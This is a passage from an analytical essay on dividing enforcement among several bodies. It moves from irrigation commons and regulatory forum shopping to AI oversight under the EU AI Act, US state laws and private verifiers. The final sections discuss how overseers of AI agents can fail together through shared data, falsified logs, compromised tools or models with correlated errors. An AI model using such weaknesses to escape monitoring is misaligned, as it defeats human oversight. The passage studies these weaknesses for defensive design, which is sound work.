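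Low fines also reduce the temptation to bribe. An offender who faces a $2 fine has little reason to pay a guard more than $2 plus whatever avoiding embarrassment is worth to him, while one who faces banishment may offer almost everything he owns. A designer who uses rising penalties can therefore safely let one guard issue warnings, but should require more people to approve severe penalties, because a guard who could banish someone alone would attract large bribes.

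### Courts by the canal

Valencia's water court has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for centuries. Its judges are the syndics of seven canals. The syndic of the canal in dispute does not help decide the case, so a farmer who accuses his own syndic is heard by syndics from other canals. The parties speak without lawyers while other farmers look on, and the judges decide immediately under the rules of the canal in dispute.

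Cheap hearings make it worthwhile to bring small complaints. If a dispute over $50 worth of water cost $500 in legal fees, a farmer would have to accept the loss or fight his neighbour. The hearings are also quick, but the court records only its decisions and not its proceedings, which makes it harder to check later whether the judges treated similar farmers alike.

In Murcia, further south, the irrigators choose their judges by lot every month, drawing five syndics and two inspectors from 30 canal communities. The mayor or his deputy presides and votes only to break a tie. A farmer who expects to need a favour next year cannot know whom to befriend. After the draw, he has at most a month to approach the seven judges, and the hearings are public.

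The neighbouring irrigators of Orihuela have a court with a single judge, who first tries to get the parties to agree. This court has also lasted, so a court doesn't need a large panel to last. Orihuela instead divides enforcement by having the farmers on each section of canal nominate guards, who can bring charges and give evidence.

### Bodies within larger bodies

Enforcers on one canal cannot solve a problem that starts on another. After the Valencia court finishes its cases, its seven syndics may hold a second meeting to decide when to introduce the rules for low water on all their canals. Each canal keeps its own rules and officials, and the syndics together handle problems that no canal could settle alone.

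The farmers who built Nepal's Chhattis Mauja irrigation system link its layers through 177 shares divided among 44 branch canals. A branch with five shares receives 5/177 of the water, supplies 5/177 of the labour and other resources, and has five of the 177 votes on important decisions. A branch that wants more water therefore has to do more work.

Even good local enforcement may fail without a larger body. Overgrazing is rare on Switzerland's shared mountain pastures, but it has occurred, among other situations, when several villages used the same pasture without common rules. Each village might have punished its own members effectively, but none could stop the others from sending more cows.

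### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Real communities that succeed differ in many ways from those that fail, so in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had volunteers play a game about a shared resource. In each round, eight players divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a common pool.

If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, the pool paid 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents in total, which was divided among the players in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group's gain over the safe investment was therefore 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents. This gain peaks at $3.24 with 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72.

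A selfish player has a reason to push the pool past 36 tokens. If the pool holds 36 and one player has put in four, a fifth earns that player 12.75 cents instead of the 5 cents it would earn elsewhere, but it costs the other seven players 8 cents together. When every player reasons this way, each puts in eight tokens. The pool then holds 64, and the group gains only $1.28, or 40 percent of what it could.

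Ostrom reports that in versions of the game without communication, players with 10 tokens each achieved 37 percent of the possible gain, close to the prediction. Players with 25 tokens each could do more damage and achieved −3 percent, which is worse than if nobody had used the pool.

| Players with 25 tokens each | Share of possible gain | Rate of broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | – |
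| Talking before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talking | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the improvement | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | – |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that could have done so but did not | 56% | 42% |

Talking helped players cooperate even though nobody could enforce a promise and players learned only the group's total. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown cheat, and the cheat usually stopped. In the 10-token version, players who could talk broke their promises in only 19 of 368 decisions and got close to the maximum gain.

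A player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. A purely selfish player would never pay, because the whole group shares the benefit. Many players paid anyway, and more often when the fee was low or the fine was large compared with the fee. Most of them fined people who had taken too much. A few appeared to take revenge by fining players who had taken little but whom they suspected of fining them earlier. Giving everyone the power to punish therefore produced both useful enforcement and over-enforcement.

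The best results came from groups that discussed and agreed on a joint plan and set their own fines. Only six groups had this opportunity, and four took it. Those four may have been more cooperative from the start, so the gap between 93 and 56 percent may not be due to the agreement alone. The players had also played the game before.

Later work casts doubt on the fines more than on the agreements. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation or the yield of a shared resource, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements were significantly more effective than the punishment.

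An outside enforcer who rarely checks may do worse than letting people talk to each other. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a similar game in ten Colombian villages. Players could talk in five of them. In the other five, a rule limited how much time each player could spend in the forest, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection in each round and a private penalty for exceeding the limit. Players under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk. The experiment tested only weak inspection, so it does not show that talking would work better than an inspector who checked half the players.

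### How the principles have fared

Researchers have since checked Ostrom's eight principles against many other communities. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás analysed 91 studies and concluded that the evidence supports the principles well. Their earlier version, from 2009, covered more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which confirmed that most of the principles were present in lasting systems and absent in failed ones.

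The review also changed the principles, for example by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, and monitoring people from monitoring the condition of the resource. A village can know who fishes in its lake and still not notice that the fish are getting smaller. Some researchers who found the principles inadequate had interpreted them very rigidly and thought that successful communities were more flexible.

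Two-thirds is good support for such general principles, but case studies cannot easily show what caused what. People who already trust each other may find it easier to set up a court and to protect a forest. A study of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users monitored more, even after allowing for how organised the groups were and how much they depended on the forest. But users may also monitor more because their forest is still worth guarding.

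Success in these studies usually means that the resource and its rules survived, which doesn't show whether the rules served everyone. Törbel denied rights to the commons to outsiders who bought land there. Some Japanese villages gave such rights to almost every household, while others gave them to fewer. A small group could manage a forest well for 500 years while keeping its poorer neighbours out.

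### Small places and local elites

Madison doubted that small communities were safer from powerful groups. He argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that a smaller society has fewer competing interests, so one of them is more likely to form a majority. The members of that majority also live closer together, so they can more easily plan to oppress everyone else.

Suppose a village has 200 voters and one landowner employs 60 of them. If his workers vote as he wishes, he needs only 41 more votes to control the council that hires the canal guards. Twenty such villages form a district with 4,000 voters, and his workers make up 1.5 percent of them. The district council should find it much easier than the village council to punish him for stealing water.

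This protection disappears if every village has a similar landowner and they work together. They would control 1,200 votes in the district, or 30 percent, the same share each controls in their own village. A larger jurisdiction is therefore harder to capture only if the powerful people in different places want different things or find it hard to cooperate.

In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), Bardhan and Mookherjee used a model of elections to compare the capture of local and national governments. In the model, some voters know what the parties propose, and campaign spending sways the rest. A wealthy lobby pays for the campaigns and gets favourable policies in return. It has more influence where fewer voters are informed and where the rich can organise more easily. Both may be true of a village where three families own most of the land and no newspaper reports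 on the council. Bardhan and Mookherjee did not conclude that local government is always more prone to capture, because a national lobby can be well organised too.

Ostrom accepted that some self-governing communities become "local tyrannies", in which a leader or small elite changes the rules only for its own benefit. She thought the danger was greatest where it is hard to leave. Farmers who depend on an irrigated field, for example, cannot take it with them, while fishermen with boats may be able to move along the coast. But where moving is easy, rule-breakers may also be able to move to a lenient enforcer.

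Her remedy was to combine local bodies with larger ones whose authority overlaps theirs. The larger bodies could settle conflicts, supply scientific knowledge, monitor how well local bodies perform and manage resources too big for one community. In the example, a villager whose council ignored the landowner's theft could complain to the district.

The remedy fits Madison's argument quite well, since the district adds people whom the landowner does not employ. But the villager needs a way to reach the district without going through the council, and the district needs the power to investigate. Ostrom's historical cases are limited evidence that this would work, since she chose ones that had survived, and few of them show an outside body rescuing a community from its own elite.

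A larger body can also destroy what it was supposed to protect. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their land and water, and the limits that local users had set lost their legal standing. The governments lacked the money and staff to enforce their own rules, so in practice anyone could take what they wanted. Ostrom cites studies of the resulting harm to forests in Thailand, Nepal, India and parts of Africa. The district in the example should therefore be able to hear appeals and punish corrupt officials, but not abolish the village's guards and courts at will.

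### Conditions to check elsewhere

Ostrom's commons share several conditions that a designer should look for before copying them.

**The users are known.** Törbel's villagers could remember who had sent too many cows to the shared pasture the summer before. Penalties that rise with each offence depend on this, because someone who can come back under a new name will only ever pay the fine for a first offence.

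**Other users can see what people take.** Anyone can count cows, and anyone found on a Japanese mountain while it was closed was plainly breaking the rules. Many of these communities chose simple rules partly because they were easy to check. Neighbours could not check a rule against intending to overfish, because they cannot see intentions.

**People deal with one another repeatedly.** Irrigators in Castellón had about 25 turns at the water each year and often lived beside the same families all their lives. Those with a bad reputation could lose help or goodwill for years, so they had a reason to follow the rules even though the fines were tiny. A crew that passes through a fishing ground only once doesn't have that reason.

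**Rule-breaking hurts the people who watch for it.** In a commons, the regulated parties are also the enforcers, which would look like capture almost anywhere else. It works because a farmer who ignores a theft may lose his own water. In the wholesale marketplace, the five price-fixing firms would gain from the violation and the buyers would pay for it. The firms could meet the first three conditions by knowing each other well, trading every day and punishing any member that cut its prices, but they would be enforcing the wrong rule.

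## Stopping the regulated from choosing their enforcer

Dividing enforcement among several bodies protects the public much less if a firm can choose which one polices it. Each body then has a reason to be more lenient than the others, because leniency attracts firms, which bring fees, jobs or influence.

### How choice rewards leniency

Suppose the wholesale marketplace replaces its market authority with two, North and South. Each of its 300 firms registers with one authority and pays it $20,000 a year. If both authorities are strict or both are lenient, each gets 150 firms. If only one becomes lenient, 100 of the other's firms move to it.

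| | South is strict | South is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| North is strict | $3 million each | North $1 million, South $5 million |
| North is lenient | North $5 million, South $1 million | $3 million each |

Each authority earns more by being lenient, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up lenient, with the same income as before and less enforcement. The five price-fixing firms get this leniency just by filling in a registration form, without bribing anyone or promising anyone a job.

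Firms may also move for good reasons, such as faster answers or more knowledgeable staff. A strict authority could attract firms if their customers valued its approval. But the marketplace's buyers lose only $10 a month each, so few will check where a seller has registered.

American banks have long been able to choose who supervises them by taking either a state or a national charter, and state examiners have tended to be more lenient than federal ones. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched federal supervisors, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. Countrywide may have had reasons other than seeking leniency, but a supervisor funded this way has a reason to keep its largest payers happy. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

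Overlapping authority removes the advantage of choosing an enforcer. Suppose North catches and punishes price-fixing 50 percent of the time and South only 10 percent. If the five firms can register with South, their expected penalty is $6 million (10 percent of the $60 million penalty), well below their $24 million gain. If both authorities can investigate every firm, and they miss violations independently, the firms escape only 45 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.9). The expected penalty rises to $33 million, so South's laxity no longer makes price-fixing profitable.

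This works only if South's decisions do not bind North. If a $1 million settlement with South stopped North from acting, the firms would hurry to settle with South. A designer can let North continue but deduct from any penalty what the firms have already paid, so that they do not pay twice for one violation. Overlap also lets the stricter authority set the standard for everyone, even when it is wrong, so innocent firms still need a tribunal.

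### When regulators compete over the same firm

Competition between regulators can also limit how much a captured regulator can favour a firm. Laffont and Pouyet (2000), in *The Subsidiarity Bias in Regulation*, modelled a firm that carries out one project in each of two countries. The firm cannot choose its regulator, because each country regulates its own project. The firm knows how efficient it is, but the regulators do not, and it can put effort into cutting costs on either project.

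A single regulator of both projects can limit the firm's information rent by asking inefficient firms to cut costs less, which makes it less profitable for an efficient firm to pose as an inefficient one. Two regulators find this harder because the firm can shift effort from one project to the other, so each demands more effort for its own project. If the firm can shift effort freely, both regulators can end up offering a fixed price, which lets the firm keep every dollar it saves. The firm then cuts costs as much as it would if the regulators knew everything, but it earns a large profit.

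But each regulator also ignores profits that go to shareholders in the other country, so it tries harder than a single regulator would to hold down the firm's profit. Competition outweighs this opposing effect when effort moves easily enough between projects.

So far, two regulators look worse than one. But Laffont and Pouyet then assume that politicians regulate only in the majority's interest. A single regulator then leaves the firm too much profit if its shareholders are in the majority, and limits profit so tightly that the firm makes too little effort if they are in the minority.

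For example, if a firm is of middling efficiency and raising a dollar in taxes costs society an extra 30 cents, the best level of effort is about 0.38 on the model's scale. A single regulator asks for none when the shareholders are in the minority, and for about 0.48 when they make up 80 percent of the population. Two competing regulators ask for 0.5 in both cases, which is too much but no longer depends on politics.

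The better arrangement depends on how much it costs society to raise public money, since taxpayers fund the firm's excess profit. If both kinds of majority are equally likely, two regulators do better than one when raising a dollar costs less than about 71 extra cents, and one does better when it costs an extra dollar or more. Between those thresholds, two do better if a shareholder majority would be small.

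Competition also constrains honest regulators, who can no longer reduce an excessive profit. The result depends on the firm having to deal with both regulators, so it is an argument for overlapping authority and offers little support for letting firms choose their regulator.

### One lead authority and its peers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies some choice of enforcer but limits what they gain from it. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with the data-protection authority in the country of its main European establishment. Many large American technology companies have put theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases. The companies had other reasons to go there, including low taxes. But Ireland gains jobs and revenue from them, so it has a reason not to drive them away even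 if nobody puts pressure on the commission.

The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision, which it must send to the other national authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities vote. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

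The Board needs a two-thirds majority at first. If it has not reached one after about two months, a simple majority is enough. Each of the 27 member states has one vote, so a company would need 10 authorities on its side to block a two-thirds majority and 14 to block a simple one. A single authority's objection can start the process. A company that wins over the lead authority can therefore still be denied a lenient decision if at least one other authority objects and most of the rest agree with the objection.

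WhatsApp received the first large fine to go through this process. In December 2020 Ireland sent its peers a draft that proposed fining the company €30 million to €50 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. Eight authorities objected. In July 2021 the Board found further violations and told Ireland to increase the fine. Ireland set it at €225 million that September, at least four and a half times its original proposal.

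Meta, which owns WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, lost two larger disputes in 2023. In the first, Ireland's draft decision accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising. The Board rejected the argument. In the second, Ireland wanted to order Meta to stop transferring Facebook users' data to the United States, but thought a fine would be disproportionate. Four authorities objected, and the Board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

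| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram advertising, January 2023 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook data transfers, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

These increases show that choosing Ireland did not protect WhatsApp and Meta from stricter authorities elsewhere. They do not prove that anyone had captured the Irish authority, which may have sincerely disagreed with its peers about the law, and the larger fines are not automatically the right ones. The cases also come from the small group in which the authorities could not agree.

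The peers have much less power before a draft exists, because they have nothing to object to. A lenient lead authority can delay its draft. The advertising decisions came more than four and a half years after the complaints behind them, which dated from May 2018. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the €1.2 billion fine. A lead authority can also keep an investigation narrow. In the advertising cases, the Board told Ireland to investigate more of what Meta did with users' data, and Ireland went to court to argue that the Board had no such power. The EU's General Court ruled against Ireland in January 2025.

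The EU adopted a procedural reform in late 2025 to deal with the delays. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. It will also have to send its peers a summary of the main issues early in an investigation, so that they can dispute the scope then rather than near the end. A company that chooses a slow authority should gain less time, although the reform cannot make that authority investigate well.

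### Buying oversight from a private regulator

The GDPR tries to limit the effects of companies choosing their regulator, but some reformers want to use that choice deliberately. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. They first described the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company that such regulators would oversee.

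They want to solve two problems at once. Governments struggle to turn general laws into technical requirements for fast-changing AI systems. If private companies do this instead, they end up making choices about safety and fairness that elected governments should make.

In their proposal, the government chooses the outcome and private regulators work out how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might analyse data from the vehicles to find dangerous behaviour, and another might find a cheaper way to meet the limit. Each car company would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulator could impose requirements and collect fines. The government would audit the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose companies had too many accidents.

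Hadfield and Clark intend regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how much safety they deliver, because every licensed regulator has to meet the government's target. If the target is clear and the government checks carefully that regulators meet it, a lenient regulator loses its licence and all its customers. If the target is vague or nobody checks, the private regulators are in the same position as North and South.

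Not all outcomes are as easy to count as car accidents. Hadfield and Clark also describe private regulators that would test whether advanced AI models could help someone make biological weapons. The government cannot wait to see how many attacks happen, so an expert group would have to judge whether each regulator's tests justified high confidence that a model was safe. A lenient regulator could more easily defend its methods in that case.

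The proposal could also work across borders without a treaty. In one example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Some inspect the data developers used to build the system, some run statistical tests on its results, and one uses panels similar to juries. One country licenses all seven, another rejects the one that uses panels, and a third rejects those that inspect only the data. A company can still choose its regulator, but only from those licensed in each country where it wants to do business. A lax regulator might win a licence in one country without gaining access to the others.

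Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a private regulator might help its customers cheat to keep their business. They cite two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to securities that later failed. The agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify the company's own aircraft and had too little money to supervise the work properly.

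They argue that the government's job could still become easier. It might watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to report one another for cheating. But the government would need its own experts and enough money to check the results. Competition may also fail to develop if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, since each would be too large a customer for a regulator to lose.

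### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Even a private regulator that nobody has bribed may neglect its work to save money. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models which government payments would prevent this. In the model, regulators first decide whether to invest in careful monitoring. AI companies see that decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely. Over time, both groups tend to copy whoever earns the most.

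A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct it should have caught.

In the main example, careful monitoring costs a regulator 1 unit more than careless monitoring and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while careless monitoring never catches one. The table shows what a regulator earns when the bounty or vigilant payment is 1.2 units.

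| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies can see how hard a regulator is trying. When it monitors carefully, they behave safely, so it earns no bounty but still pays for the monitoring. It then stops monitoring carefully, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 2 units, careful monitoring would earn 0.2 if companies were always unsafe, but it would still lose 1 once they responded by behaving safely.

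A vigilant payment rewards the regulator for deterring violations. If companies are safe only under careful monitoring, the regulator keeps the payment only by monitoring carefully. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of that monitoring, so 1.2 units is enough here.

Vigilant payments do not always keep regulators careful. If every company is safe anyway, a careless regulator has no violations to miss and earns more than a careful one, so standards may slip until some companies notice. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a careful regulator misses too many violations to cover its costs.

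Bova and colleagues see an advantage in that second weakness. They assume that taking some risks benefits society if the danger is small and caution would slow development a lot. A government regulator that always monitored carefully would deter more unsafe conduct but also slow companies down when society would prefer the risk. Private regulators tend to give up monitoring then, because it does not pay. This favours private regulators only if the model is right about when risks are worth taking. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to people outside the companies, over-regulation matters less and stronger incentives become easier to justify.

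Bova and colleagues' model leaves out the central danger of choice, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. They expect that real companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably. They also do not model capture.

A simple extension shows how much this could matter. Let *c* be the extra cost of careful monitoring, *m* the extra fees a lenient regulator attracts, and *q* the chance that the government discovers a missed violation and takes back the payment *g*. A careful regulator earns *g* − *c*, and a lenient one earns *m* + (1 − *q*)*g* on average. The careful regulator earns more only if *g* is greater than (*c* + *m*)/*q*. Suppose careful monitoring costs $1 million. If leniency attracts no extra fees and the government discovers every missed violation, a payment just above $1 million is enough. If leniency attracts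 $2 million in extra fees and the government discovers only half of the missed violations, the payment has to exceed $6 million.

The government therefore needs a way to find violations that the private regulator missed. It could inspect a random sample of companies itself, or assign companies a second regulator that they did not choose. Either would restore some of the overlap between enforcers that a market in regulators removes.

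### Who can enforce AI rules now

Existing arrangements for AI differ in how much choice of enforcer they give companies. The European Union's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026, it has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. A company cannot escape the Commission's oversight by moving its headquarters to another member state.

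But if the Commission does nothing, no national authority can act in its place. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Commission can choose whether to intervene against a general-purpose model, even after a serious incident. The Act gives citizens no right to sue, though they may be able to use other EU laws. A panel of scientists can send the Commission formal warnings, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but neither group can take over the Commission's role.

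National authorities generally enforce the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in education or the courts. These rules will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. If one country restricts a dangerous system, other countries or the Commission have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. A lenient authority in a company's home country therefore cannot protect its system everywhere in the EU.

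Companies still have some influence over who polices them, because jurisdiction can depend on a business decision. Under a 2026 amendment, the AI Office takes over from national authorities when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A firm selling an AI agent that marks exams would answer to the AI Office if it used its own model, and to national authorities if it used another company's. Few firms, though, would develop a model just to change regulators.

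Companies also make the initial decision about whether a system is high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, experts who examined 106 uses of AI could not clearly classify nearly 40 percent of them. A company with an unclear case can choose the classification that spares it most of the rules. National authorities may check that choice, but only if they notice the system.

In the United States, much of the new AI law comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both put duties on large AI developers. Each state's attorney general can sue developers that break that state's law. A company that serves both states cannot choose which one enforces against it, and a settlement in California would not stop New York from enforcing its own law. Smaller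 developers may fall outside both laws, even if their agents are dangerous.

California has also created a role for private verifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) record that both bills became law on 9 September 2026. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The state has until January 2028 to certify them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on his website.

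SB 813 resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal but leaves out their requirement that every company buy oversight, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to seek certification. If certification becomes more valuable, perhaps because customers or insurers ask for it, more companies will take part, but they will also have more to gain from finding a lenient verifier. The state will then have to compare how verifiers judge similar models and be willing to withdraw certification from lax verifiers. Verifiers may also depend on developers for access to the models they test.

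AB 1405 regulates AI auditors through a state registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Such reports could expose lenient auditors whose customers have no reason to complain.

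The federal government can investigate as well. In September 2026 Reuters reported that an official had confirmed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The commission enforces consumer-protection and competition law nationwide, and companies cannot opt out of its investigations. However, it may close an inquiry without taking action.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies much more on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor that a company can replace has a reason to be careful about how it reports a serious problem. The accord would be stronger if someone other than the companies appointed the auditors and received their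 reports directly.

| Arrangement | Who may act | What can prevent action | Can the company choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission's own inaction | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | National authorities or the AI Office | A successful objection to a national measure | Slightly, through how it builds and classifies the system |
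| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | The attorney general's inaction or federal pre-emption | No |
| California's SB 813 | Certified private verifiers | The company's refusal to take part | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The commission | The commission's own inaction | No |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | A company's refusal to cooperate | Yes, at least over whether to take part |

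Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove some of these enforcers. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot cancel those laws by itself, so their opponents still need Congress or the courts.

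The effect of pre-emption would depend on what replaced the state laws. Congress could set one national standard and let both federal officials and state attorneys general enforce it. Companies would then face one set of rules but several enforcers. If Congress instead gave enforcement to a single federal agency, a company would have to influence only that agency. If it blocked state laws without replacing them, the company would have no enforcer to influence.

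### The case for one national enforcer

Dividing enforcement among several bodies can leave each too weak to do the job. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, only some of whom worked on enforcing the AI Act. METR, a private organisation that mainly tests what AI agents can do, had 30 staff for that narrower task. The AI Office paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, while METR offered $200,000 to $340,000 and leading AI companies often paid more. National authorities are trying to hire from the same small group of experts. If 27 countries each hire two good specialists, none may have a team that can examine an advanced agent, whereas a single office with all 54 might.

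A single enforcer can also be more consistent. If experts cannot agree on whether a system is high-risk, 27 authorities probably will not either. A company might then have to redesign the same product for different countries, despite trying to obey the law in all of them. Small firms would suffer most, since they cannot afford lawyers in every country.

Separate systems also cost more to run. California officials estimated that the July 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If all 50 states created similar registries at the same price, the total would be $250 million to $500 million a year. Smaller states would probably spend less, but each state would still pay for much of the same work.

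One enforcer may also detect violations that several separate enforcers would miss. An AI agent can cause harm through a combination of one company's model, another's software and a third's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect, because no single company or authority has all the relevant information.

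These are strong reasons to share expertise and information, but weaker reasons to give one body the only power to act. AI enforcement could copy American policing, which has many patrol forces and few crime laboratories. One well-paid national laboratory would test models and send its full results to a federal agency and every state attorney general. A company could not choose a lenient laboratory, and any enforcer could bring a case if the others refused, but they would all rely on the same test results.

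## Finding hidden capture and failures that strike every body at once

If a federal agency and fifty state attorneys general all relied on one laboratory's tests, a single bribe or mistake there could mislead all 51, even though they have separate budgets, staff and legal powers. Their agreement would also make the wrong result look more trustworthy.

### Why extra bodies stop helping

If five bodies each have a 20 percent chance of capture and fail independently, the chance that all five are captured is only 0.03 percent. If half of each body's risk instead comes from one shared event that captures them all, such as a party gaining the power to appoint all five heads, that chance is at least 10 percent.

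Let *c* be the chance of the shared event, and *r* the chance of capturing any one body separately if it does not happen. The chance that all *n* bodies are captured is *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ. With *c* at 0.1 and *r* at about 0.11, each body's own risk is still 20 percent.

| Number of bodies | All captured, if independent | All captured, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
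| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 10.0% |

A second body still helps, but adding more after the third makes almost no difference. Halving the chance of the shared event would cut the risk for five bodies to about 5 percent, which is lower than any number of extra bodies could bring it.

These figures apply when any one body can punish a violation on its own. If three of the five must agree, the shared event raises the failure rate from 5.8 percent to 11 percent. If all five must agree, it lowers the rate from 67 percent to 50 percent. One captured body is then enough to block a sanction, so also capturing the other four does no further damage.

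### Landau's case for overlap and Sagan's reply

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for backups in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He argued that overlap between agencies, which administrative reformers tended to treat as waste, can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. For example, giving a car a second braking circuit doubles the cost, but if each circuit fails on one journey in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail together on only one journey in a million.

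Unlike braking circuits, guards and inspectors know about one another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

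A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Adding a guard can introduce such a fault, because the new guard might be a traitor. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being one, and one traitor is enough to let the attackers in, the risk is about 5 percent with five guards and 18 percent with twenty. Enforcement bodies that share confidential files have a similar problem, since any one of them can warn a firm about an inspection.

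Social shirking means doing less because others will do the work. Suppose one inspector working alone catches half of all violations. If two inspectors rely on each other and each catches only a quarter, together they catch about 44 percent (1 − 0.75²), less than the one inspector caught alone.

Overcompensation happens when people feel safer and take more risks. The wholesale marketplace might hire more monitors and then let AI agents trade much faster. If the extra monitors halved the share of violations that escaped, but faster trading tripled the number of violations, 50 percent more would escape than before.

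Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance and thought the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) objected that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended a risk-analysis approach.

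This debate is mostly theoretical, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many inspectors are too many, but it suggests some precautions. Each body could record its findings before it sees anyone else's, which makes shirking easier to notice. The marketplace could also limit trading speed until it has measured how much the new monitors catch.

### Where to look for a common cause

A designer can look for shared weaknesses by listing what each enforcement body needs to do its job.

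- **Money.** If one fee pays for all five bodies and a few large firms pay most of it, those firms can threaten all five budgets by leaving the marketplace.
- **Staff.** If every body recruits from the same industry, that industry's job offers can influence all of them.
- **Data.** If every body reads logs that the regulated firms produce, a firm that falsifies its logs has to do so only once.
- **Tools.** If one supplier provides the software that flags suspicious trades, a faulty or malicious update can blind every body on the same day.

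For each item, the designer can ask how many bodies would still catch a violation if that item failed. If none would, the marketplace effectively has a single enforcer for that kind of violation.

### AI overseers that make the same mistakes

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks other agents' actions or messages for violations. Five bodies that bought overseers from five different companies might expect five independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

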